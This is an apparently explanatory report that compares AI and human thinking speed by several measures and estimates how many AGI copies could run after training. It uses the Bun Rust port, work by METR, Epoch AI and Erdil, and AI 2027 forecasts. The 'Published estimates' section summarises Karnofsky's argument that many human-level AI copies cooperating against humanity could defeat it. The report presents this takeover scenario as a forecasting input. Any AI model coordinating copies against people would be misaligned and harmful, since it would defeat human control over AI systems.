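A brain emulation's speed can be compared directly with a person's, because each simulated second corresponds to one second of a person's life. A language model has no equivalent unit of time, but its output can be compared with a person's in words, bits of information, arithmetic or finished work. Depending on the measure, a model that writes 50 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, is anywhere from 44 times faster than a person to 200 times slower.

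### Words

At three quarters of a word per token, 50 tokens per second is 37.5 words per second, or 2,250 words per minute. People in a typing study described by The New York Times (2024) averaged 51 words per minute, and a small fraction reached 120. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites 160 words per minute as the recommended pace for narrating a presentation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) puts the reading speed for non-fiction at 238 words per minute.

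| Human activity | Words per minute | Advantage of a model at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 | 44 times |
| Fast typing | 120 | 19 times |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | 14 times |
| Reading | 238 | 9 times |

Erdil assumed fewer words per token and a typist who manages one word per second, and also found the model about 20 times faster.

These ratios compare writing speeds, but writing is rarely the slow part of intellectual work. Someone who finishes 1,000 words of a difficult report in an eight-hour day averages about two words per minute, because most of the day goes into deciding what to write. A model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a short answer. Comparing writing speeds therefore counts the model's reasoning as output but leaves out the time the person spends thinking.

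### Arithmetic

If one counts operations, however, language models are slower than people. Erdil assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate, and 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token for a leading language model in early 2024. A computer with the brain's capacity could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. A model that writes 50 tokens per second is 20 to 200 times slower than a person by this measure. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could do far more work in parallel.

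The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. With Carlsmith's lowest figure, 10¹³ FLOP/s, human speed would be 10 to 100 tokens per second, so a model generating 50 tokens per second would be about as fast as a person. With his highest, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, human speed would be at least 100,000 tokens per second.

One of Erdil's commenters called the idea of computational equivalence fraught. No person can multiply a million pairs of numbers per second, so an estimate of the brain's computing power describes only the arithmetic that a computer might need to match it. Such an estimate can show how much computing a token takes relative to a second of brain activity, but not whether a machine or a person would solve a problem sooner.

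### Bits of information

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and 10 bits are enough to choose among about 1,000. To measure a person's rate, they count the different actions a task allows, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, and then divide the information in the person's choices by the time taken.

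Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters per second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English is predictable, so the true figure is much lower. Zheng and Meister use 1 bit per character, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits per second. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per character. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

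Zheng and Meister checked whether slow fingers were the cause by looking at contests in which people take in information first and act on it later.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |

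Expert players of the video game StarCraft also work at about 10 bits per second. The highest rates in the survey are 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. These rates vary partly because of the choice of unit. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if researchers count its sounds but only about 13 if they count its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025).

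At 1 bit per character, a token of 3.75 characters carries nearly 4 bits, so 50 tokens per second is about 190 bits per second. This is 19 times faster than the fast typist, the same ratio as before, because both calculations use the same conversion from words to bits. Counting bits also allows comparison with activities that don't involve words. No activity in the survey exceeds 50 bits per second, so the model's output is faster than all of them. Zheng and Meister expect engineers to redesign roads one day for machines that think at kilobits per second. In text, one kilobit per second is about 270 tokens per second, which some commercial services already exceed.

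Critics say the estimate ignores most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a brain-implant company, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. That figure is too high because it treats every position as equally likely at every moment, whereas joints move smoothly and their next positions are mostly predictable. Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for AGI.

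A more serious problem for forecasting is that the rate counts choices and leaves out the thinking behind them, so it doesn't show how fast a person or model thinks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before giving a ten-token answer produces about 38 bits in 200 seconds.

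The two measures disagree because the brain seems to use far more arithmetic per bit than a language model does. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and produces 10 bits per second uses 10¹⁴ FLOP for each bit. A language model uses between 3 × 10¹⁰ and 3 × 10¹¹, or roughly 400 to 4,000 times less. Either a person puts far more thought into each word, or most of the brain's arithmetic contributes little to the choice of words. Zheng and Meister find the same puzzle within the brain, where a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person produces. They can explain why the parts that handle the senses and movement need so many neurons, but not why the parts that make decisions do.

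Future systems may also stop reasoning in words. Xie and Alanwar report that models that reason in images, or in streams of numbers never turned into text, do better on several tasks than models that write out their reasoning. Such a system could pass on far more than 4 bits at each step, and its speed in tokens would be a poor measure of how fast it thinks.

### Time to finish a task

Forecasters mostly want to know how soon an AGI would finish a piece of research, or how long its supervisors would have to react to what it does. Both depend on how long it takes to complete tasks. This measure also avoids having to decide how much thought a token represents. If a person and a model can do the same task to the same standard, one can define the model's human speed as:

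real-time token rate = tokens the model needs ÷ seconds the person needs

The time a model takes to finish a task depends as much on how many tokens it writes as on how fast it writes them. The table covers a task that takes a person one hour, done by a model that writes 50 tokens per second.

| Tokens the model needs | Real-time token rate | Time the model takes | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
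| 10,000 | 3 per second | 3 minutes | 18 times faster |
| 100,000 | 28 per second | 33 minutes | 1.8 times faster |
| 1,000,000 | 278 per second | 5.6 hours | 5.6 times slower |

The same model may use few tokens on one problem and many on another that a person would find equally hard. Failed attempts add to the total. If an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a compiler) succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average. Without an automatic test, a person also has to check which attempt succeeded, and that can take longer than the attempt itself.

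METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes a widely quoted "time horizon" for each leading model. It measures the length of tasks the model can complete, not how fast the model works. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), people and AI agents attempted 170 tasks. The researchers recorded how long people took when they succeeded, but only how often the agents succeeded. They then fitted a curve to find the task length, in human time, at which each agent succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, whether the model itself needs 20 minutes or two days.

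METR (2026) warns against reading the time horizon as how long an AI can work independently, and adds that AI systems are usually much faster than people at tasks they solve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as typically several times faster, depending on the model, the task and the setup. This is useful evidence that today's agents are at least as fast as people at work they can do. But half of an agent's attempts fail at its own time horizon, so an agent five times faster on each attempt is only 2.5 times faster per success there. The human times are also uncertain, since METR uses expert estimates for some tasks.

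### The Bun port

A software project from May 2026 shows that a job can finish quickly because many copies of an AI work on it at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs and builds JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Translating all 535,496 lines took 11 days. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the translation 33 times faster in calendar time. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

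About 50 automated workflows did the translation. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote or repaired code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each, for a total of about 64 copies.

If 64 copies ran throughout, they worked 16,900 hours in total. Three engineers would work 5,400 hours in a year, at 1,800 hours each, so each copy got about a third as much done per hour as an engineer. But Sumner gives 64 as the peak number, and if an average of about 20 copies were busy, a copy and an engineer would have done the same amount per hour. In either case, the project finished early mainly because many copies worked day and night, not because each one was fast.

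The 64 copies wrote 690 million tokens in total, or about 730 per second. Each copy averaged only 11 tokens per second because the copies also had to read code and wait for tools, and probably because some were idle. Most of what they wrote was not part of the finished program. The final change added about a million lines of code, so Claude wrote nearly 700 tokens per line, including its reasoning, reviews and discarded versions, whereas a line of code usually takes only about ten tokens.

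These figures also give a rough real-time token rate. If 690 million tokens replaced 5,400 hours of an engineer's work, one hour corresponds to about 128,000 tokens, or 35 tokens per second. A copy that wrote 50 tokens per second without pausing would be about 1.4 times as fast as an engineer at work, and because it could run all 8,760 hours of the year, it would do the work of about seven engineers. If case B needed as many tokens as Claude did, it would have the same real-time rate. It would then run at nearly twice human speed in a full batch, at 64 tokens per second, and at up to 37 times human speed if a lone copy could reach its ceiling of 1,280 tokens per second.

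The estimate of 35 is no more reliable than Sumner's guess about the engineers. The port was also unusually well suited to AI. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, the copies could work on 1,448 files separately, and a test suite with more than a million checks showed them what was still wrong. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, then watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and corrected them as needed. The new version had 19 known regressions, which the team later fixed. A project without a clear specification or automatic tests could require far more tokens per hour of human work.

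### When only part of the work gets faster

Most tasks include steps that faster thinking does not shorten, such as running a test or waiting for another person. If a fraction p of the original time goes into steps that AI does s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole task speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

By Amdahl's law, the parts of a task that don't get faster limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a project takes a person ten days, with eight spent thinking and writing and two waiting for tests. An AI that thinks and writes ten times faster needs 0.8 days for the first part but still waits two days for the tests. It finishes in 2.8 days, about 3.6 times faster than the person. An AI that thinks and writes a thousand times faster finishes in just over two days, less than five times faster than the person.

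Physical experiments further limit how much a faster AI can speed up research. If a biologist spends one week planning an experiment and three weeks growing cells, an AI that plans a hundred times faster shortens the work by only about a quarter.

The Bun port shows the same effect in software. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies needed about two days to write the new code and 12 hours to fix compiler errors, which stop a program from being built. Test runs on the project's build servers then lasted from 8 May to 14 May. Writing the first version ten times faster would have saved 1.8 of the 11 days, making the whole project only 1.2 times faster. Faster copies would also have shortened the repairs between test runs, but not the tests themselves, some of which take more than a minute each. The machine the copies shared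 caused other delays. A single slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times after running out of disk space.

The formula assumes that a fast AI follows the same steps as a person, but it may not need to. An AI that can do the equivalent of a year's thinking with little compute might plan one experiment where a person would have tried five, or run all five at the same time. Its owners can also buy faster test servers. So the limit applies to a fixed way of working, and how far an AGI could get around it will vary by field.

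### Whether mastering a task implies doing it quickly

The fastest AI systems now write well over 1,000 tokens per second, so a tenfold slowdown would still leave more than 100. Some people expect AGI to think no faster than a person, and perhaps ten times slower, because more capable models are usually larger, larger models are usually slower, and the models of 2023 already took about 50 milliseconds per token. Erdil's square-root rule supports the link between size and speed. Under this rule, a model that now writes 50 tokens per second would drop to five if it were 100 times as large. But later software usually gets the same ability from a smaller network.

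A commenter on Erdil's post argued that, historically, whenever AI has learned to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Early computers could do only arithmetic, but they were already much faster at it than any person. Models also produce text and pictures much faster than writers and artists do, whatever the quality of the results.

Erdil objected that "far faster" can mean very different amounts. Computers multiply whole numbers at least 10 billion times faster than people, but produce text only about 20 times faster. Developers can also make a model faster by giving it fewer layers and accepting worse answers, so comparing speeds is of little use unless the quality of the answers is held fixed.

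Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers were much weaker, with ratings of 2,400 to 2,500. Erdil argued that even these could have matched the best players if given orders of magnitude more time per move, so they were as good as the best people but slower. He thinks we overlook such cases because nobody says that AI has mastered a game until it wins at normal speed, which makes the historical rule true by definition.

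Another commenter doubted that more time would have been enough. Chess programs of that era examined huge numbers of positions, and the number grows exponentially with each further move they look ahead. A long search could run out of memory on a home computer, which might have had only 16 megabytes. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people gained more from the extra time than programs did, because they concentrated on the most promising lines. A third participant pointed out that Erdil had compared a program with unlimited time to a person playing at normal speed, and had not claimed that the program would win if both had unlimited time.

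On that reading, Erdil's example works in principle, though nobody has shown how much time a 1997 home computer would have needed. It also proves less than it seems to, because even a 1950 computer could play perfect chess by exhaustive search, given enough time. One commenter therefore proposed a narrower rule: once a system that learns from data reaches human level at a task, it can also do that task significantly faster than a person. This rule excludes hand-written search programs like Deep Blue, and nobody in the discussion gave a clear counterexample.

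Erdil accepted part of the historical argument. He agreed that the computing an AI needs to match the best people tends to fall steeply, so an AI can go from much slower than people to much faster within a short time. He attributed this to better software and greater total computing power rather than to faster individual steps. Another commenter added that computers now do anything they could do at human level 20 years ago much faster, simply because the hardware improved.

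Another participant predicted that AI would eventually be at least 10 to 100 times faster than a startup founder at everything a founder does, except when it has to wait for other people. Erdil thought he would probably agree that, for any given task, some AI system could be that much faster if it had enough computing power.

The first AGI will, by definition, have only just reached human level at the last of the abilities it needs. It may be slow at tasks that require those abilities, with long reasoning and many failed attempts, while being many times faster than a person at work that earlier models had already mastered. The historical pattern gives good reason to expect the slow tasks to speed up within a few years, but it does not show that they will be fast at the start.

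## Counting the copies available at launch

When training ends, the computers that trained an AGI become free to run it. The amount of computing used in training therefore gives a first estimate of how many copies a developer could run at launch.

### From training cost to number of copies

Training a language model with N active weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. Running the trained model takes only about 2N FLOP per token, because it doesn't require calculating how to adjust the weights.

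If training takes T seconds, the cluster does 6ND ÷ T FLOP of useful work per second. A copy that processes r tokens per second needs 2N × r FLOP/s. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of copies:

copies = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ (2N × r) = 3D ÷ (r × T)

The number of copies that the training hardware can run does not depend on the size of the network. A network ten times as large needs ten times the hardware to train in the same time, but each copy also needs ten times the hardware to run.

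If a developer trains a model on 3 × 10¹³ tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the same cluster can then run about a million copies at 10 tokens per second, or about 100,000 at 100 tokens per second. In both cases the copies together process about 10 million tokens per second, three times the cluster's rate during training.

The formula agrees with an earlier estimate for GPT-4. *Counting AGIs* quotes a calculation that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on its training chips, at 10 words per second each. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, but unconfirmed reports say it used about 13 trillion tokens over about 95 days. From those figures, the formula gives about 360,000 copies.

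The number of these copies equivalent to one person depends on the real-time token rate. The port of Bun suggested a rate of about 35 tokens per second for programming. At that rate, the example cluster could run about 300,000 copies. If they ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 1.4 million engineers.

The number of training tokens matters more than anything else in the formula, and a brain-like system might need far less experience than a language model. If case A could learn its work from 30 years of experience at ten passes per second, it would train on only 9.5 × 10⁹ passes. A cluster just fast enough to finish this training in 100 days could run about 330 copies at human speed. But the 53 chips needed just to hold the weights could run about 1,200. Memory therefore sets the number of copies for a brain-like network such as case A. The estimate of a million copies comes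 from the amount of text a language model is trained on.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the cluster runs the model as efficiently as it trained it. In training, the chips process long stretches of text at once, which uses more of their arithmetic capacity than generating text does. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that training uses 40% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) assumes 5% to 30% for running models. With those figures, the formula overestimates the number of copies by a factor of 1.3 to 8. Developers can recover some of the lost speed by storing each weight in fewer bits after training, since newer chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers.

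Long contexts cause a much larger error, as case B shows. Training its model on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 580 of the accelerators from the worked cases could do this in 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, and together they have 110 terabytes of memory. Even if the weights took up no space, a million copies would get about 100 megabytes each, enough for a context of fewer than 2,000 tokens with a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, each copy needs 6 gigabytes, so only about 17,000 copies fit.

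This limit depends on memory capacity, so slowing the copies down does not make room for more of them. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes the same problem in agent services, where a lack of memory can leave both the arithmetic units and the memory bandwidth underused. The 17,000 copies in case B could each run at up to 42 tokens per second, close to the human rate estimated from the Bun port, and slowing them to 10 tokens per second would not increase their number.

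When contexts are long, the number of copies also depends on the size of the network. A network with ten times as many active weights needs a training cluster ten times as large, but in common designs its cache grows by much less. Owners of larger models therefore have room for more long-context copies, even though the simple formula gives the same number for any size.

Agents rely on long contexts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on the model marketplace OpenRouter were already in the cache. A provider can move an agent's cache to cheaper, slower memory while the agent waits for a program to finish. Copies that start from the same instructions can also share the cache for those instructions.

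Even estimates that allow for context can be too high. The research group Epoch AI rates chips by how many requests they could serve at once if each request had 262,000 tokens in the cache and processed about 1,000 new ones. When Epoch tested its predictions with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached about half the predicted throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT.

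The formula also underestimates the number of copies because it counts only the computation spent on D tokens of text and leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If this doubles the total computation and the developer still finishes in 100 days, the cluster must be twice as large and can run twice as many copies. But reinforcement learning often teaches models to write more reasoning for each task, so some of the extra capacity goes into longer answers.

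The other simplification is the assumption that the developer has only the cluster used for the final training run. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2025 and used about 44% of them to run models. A developer like that could also run the new system on the chips it uses to run models, if it were willing to stop serving customers with them.

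### Published estimates

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argued that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, because there could be so many copies of them. This influential argument added to other writers' earlier warnings that a superintelligent AI could invent new weapons or manipulate people with great skill.

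Karnofsky based his numbers on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the brain to estimate the computing power that transformative AI would need. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for running one copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He compared this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He added that the owner might prefer fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, but he expected their total output to be at least as high.

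Karnofsky's total is far higher than the example's because it implies much more training. At 10 tokens per second, a copy that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s has 5 × 10¹² active weights. Using 10³⁰ FLOP to train a model of that size would mean processing 3.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens, about a thousand times as many as in the example. Most of the training would have to come from something other than human-written text, such as practice on simulated tasks.

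One reader asked whether the computing power would be available after training. A company that owns its supercomputer can use it again, but one that rents chips and has spent its whole budget on training has no money left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that a developer able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project had succeeded. He also expected that, as computing became cheaper, someone would soon have twice the resources needed for training. If he is right, many copies would probably be running soon after launch, though not necessarily on the first day.

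Dean's forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He expects the leading AI company to have the equivalent of 15 to 20 million H100s by the end of 2027. The company would use 6% of this computing power to run about a million copies at 500 words per second, which he counts as 50 times human thinking speed. Most of these copies would run on chips designed for inference.

Each copy in Dean's forecast gets about as much computing power as one H100. At 20% of its rated speed, an H100 can do enough arithmetic to run a model with 300 billion active weights at 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. The number of copies is therefore reasonable for that much hardware, but the speed is harder to achieve. Erdil's model gave top speeds of only 106 to 215 tokens per second on H100s, so the forecast needs the special chips. By the rate estimated from the Bun port, 670 tokens per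 second is only 19 times human speed. Dean warns that his figures for how AI companies will use their chips depend heavily on the rapid progress assumed in the scenario.

Denain and colleagues instead asked how much work OpenAI's hardware could do in 2025. They first estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways:

1. They assumed that the chips OpenAI used to run models could do about 10²⁵ FLOP per day. If GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, those chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
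2. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, and with a quarter as many tokens again for business customers, that comes to about 20 trillion tokens.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. Denain and colleagues converted this into a number of digital workers in two ways. If people think at 380 words per minute for eight hours, a day's work is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Their final estimate, which draws on both comparisons, is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

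Epoch AI, where the three work, also gives an estimate based on the brain's computing power. If each worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same hardware could run only about 100,000 workers, one seventieth of the main estimate. The interval is wide mostly because of uncertainty about what counts as one worker, which better knowledge of OpenAI's chips would not remove.

Newer estimates cover the whole industry's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li calculated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. A company with a tenth of that memory could run 3 to 17 million agents on a leading model.

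Shorter contexts allow many more copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers a hypothetical in which all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 serve Kimi K2.6, an open model. With about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, the chips could write about 20 billion tokens per second, according to Epoch's summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. At 35 tokens per second each, that would be enough for 570 million copies.

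| Estimate | Computers | Copies | Speed or kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, short contexts | one training cluster | 300,000 | 35 tokens per second |
| Case B, contexts of 100,000 tokens | one training cluster | 17,000 | up to 42 tokens per second |
| Karnofsky | one training run, about 2036 | several hundred million, for a year | human speed |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's chips, end of 2027 | 1 million | 500 words per second |
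| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million | a person's eight-hour day |
| Li | all AI memory shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million | agents on leading models |

The figures for existing models do not describe AGI, because a digital worker in these estimates is equivalent to one person only on tasks that AI can already do. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If a model fails at part of a person's job, running more copies of it will not let it replace that person.

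### What a developer reports running

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. That is roughly three times the combined staff of the leading AI companies in 2025, as estimated by Denain and colleagues, but far below the millions that their method gives for a single large company.

The figure is the number of agents Anthropic chose to run on one platform, not how many it could run. Customers use much of the company's computing power, and its researchers need chips for training and experiments. An agent may also spend much of its time waiting for programs to finish, as the copies in the Bun port did, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they complete.

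*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, another part of AI 2027, sets a much higher bar for a "superhuman coder". A company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as an engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers would need 30,000 agents, the same number as on Anthropic's platform. Those agents would produce as much as 900,000 engineers if the work divided perfectly.

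More agents do not help if people cannot check their work quickly enough. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers can check 1,000 changes a day, going from 30,000 agents to 60,000 only adds to the backlog, unless other copies can take over the reviewing.

### A few fast copies or many slow ones

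An owner with enough hardware for 100,000 copies could instead run fewer copies at a higher speed. At two and a half times the speed, the same hardware could run 40,000 copies if the cost per token stayed the same. But if Anthropic's fast-mode prices reflect real costs, each token costs twice as much at that speed, and the hardware could run only 20,000. The number of copies falls much further near the top speed. At Erdil's limit for Llama 3.1 405B, which is twice the speed at 167 times the cost per token, the owner could run only about 300.

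*Counting AGIs* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the resources used to train the model could run "millions of instances" of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. With short contexts and no loss of efficiency, the example cluster could run only about 30,000 copies at ten times the human rate of 35 tokens per second. Running a million copies at that speed would take 34 times as much hardware. Amodei could still be right if models need far fewer tokens per hour of human work, or if training uses much more computation than 3 × 10¹³ tokens of text require.

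The economist Robin Hanson studied a similar choice for brain emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). Because the brain works in many parallel parts, he expects that an emulation could run twice as fast on about twice as much hardware, over a very wide range of speeds. A given amount of thinking would then cost about the same whether a fast emulation did it in an hour or a slow one took a month, so employers could choose the speed that suited the job. Hanson guesses that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a person. Emulations that control physical machines would match the speed of those machines, and managers would run faster than their staff so that each manager could coordinate more workers.

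Hanson's analysis also has a lower speed limit, below which slowing an emulation further saves little money because it still needs nearly as much memory as a fast one. Language models with long contexts reach this limit at fairly high speeds, as the 17,000 copies in case B did. At high speeds, delays between chips raise the cost, so on GPUs cost rises in proportion to speed over a much narrower range than Hanson expects for emulations. Hardware with a separate circuit for each connection would come closer to his assumption.

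Some buyers can now directly measure the tradeoff between how many agents a system serves and how fast each one runs. Artificial Analysis' *AI Hardware Benchmarking & Performance Analysis* describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, with up to 200 turns and more than 100,000 tokens, to find the largest number of users a system can serve at each target speed. The hardware that serves the most agents at a low speed may not serve the most at a high speed.

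### Work that divides and work that must follow an order

Whether it is better to run fewer, faster copies depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Extra copies shorten only the part they can divide among themselves, while faster copies shorten all of the thinking. For example, if a project takes one person 1,000 hours of thought, all of it in sequence, 1,000 copies at human speed would still need 1,000 hours, while a smaller number at ten times human speed would need 100.

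| Copies | Time if 10% must be done in sequence | Time if 1% must be done in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at human speed | 101 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 at ten times human speed (same cost per token) | 10.9 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 at ten times human speed (ten times the cost per token) | 19 hours | 10.9 hours |

Even at ten times the cost per token, the fast copies finish the first project more than five times sooner. When only 1% of the work is sequential, the extra cost cancels the advantage. When none of the work is sequential, as when copies answer separate customers or search separate files, the owner gets more done with slow copies.

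A lot of research work cannot be divided. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. No number of extra engineers could do it in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before planning the next one. Training runs also contain long chains of calculation where each step needs the previous result. More chips allow more experiments at once, but do not necessarily shorten any single experiment.

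Better tools can turn some sequential work into parallel work. An accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell also mentions Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several agents on one project. Such tools can increase the share of a project that copies can divide among themselves, but the necessary tools may not exist when the first AGI does.

Copies of one system have large advantages over a team of people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and context, and can exchange code and experimental records without years of education. One copy can read the background to a problem, then pass everything it has read to a thousand others, each of which tries a different solution. The emulations in Hanson's book similarly make short-lived copies of themselves for a single task.

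The same similarity makes large groups of copies less useful than you would expect from their number. Two teams that independently write the same paper produce only one useful paper. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make copies more varied through further training and different experience, though copies with different weights cost more to run.

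Suppose one copy solves 10% of a set of hard problems, and a test can recognise a correct answer. Ten copies would solve about 65% of the problems if their attempts were independent, but only 10% if they all succeeded and failed on the same ones. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their answers are partly random but all copies share the same weaknesses.

A shortage of computing power for experiments can also limit what extra copies contribute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an economic model in which AI research needs both thinking and computing power. Under one assumption about how easily thinking can replace computing power, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up progress by at most about 30 times on a fixed stock of chips. The limit depends heavily on that assumption, and nobody has measured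 how easily thinking can replace computing power in research done by AI.

### Experiments with equal computing budgets

In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), Sharma and Chopra tested a smaller version of the choice by giving models a fixed number of tokens and comparing two ways of using them. The models either made independent attempts and took a vote on the answer, or made a series of attempts that each built on the previous ones. Across five open models and three difficult reasoning benchmarks, the sequential method did better in 95.6% of the configurations, with accuracy gains of up to 46.7%.

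*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers prompted models to keep thinking after they had finished, and accuracy rose at first and then fell. Spending the same budget on independent attempts and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by up to 20% compared with extending a single attempt. The two results are compatible if revising an earlier attempt is a better use of tokens than prompting the model to keep thinking.

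Some problems strongly favour one long chain of reasoning over many short ones. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri and colleagues studied how to decide which points in a network are connected, where a solver must follow a path one link at a time. They showed that one long chain can do as well on such problems as exponentially many short ones. A short attempt stops before the end of the path, and a vote among many unfinished attempts cannot supply the missing steps.

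Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using 180 configurations with the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changes what is possible next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked without checking each other also let far more errors through than teams with a coordinator.

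These experiments hold the number of tokens equal, but not the waiting time. At 50 tokens per second, 16 copies writing 10,000 tokens each in parallel finish in 200 seconds, while one copy writing all 160,000 in sequence takes 53 minutes. If a task needs the longer line of reasoning, a developer can shorten the wait only by paying for a faster copy or finding a model that needs fewer tokens.

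## Estimating how long training takes

A person takes about 30 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, to grow up and become expert at a demanding job. If an AGI ran in real time and needed as much experience, one copy learning alone would also take 30 years. Cannell expects training to take about a month, because many copies can learn together.

A thousand copies that share one set of weights gather experience a thousand times as fast as one copy, and each learns from the experience of all the others. At perfect efficiency, they would gather 10⁹ seconds of experience in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Cannell made this argument to a critic who had imagined an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, replying that a thousand parallel copies are almost as good for training.

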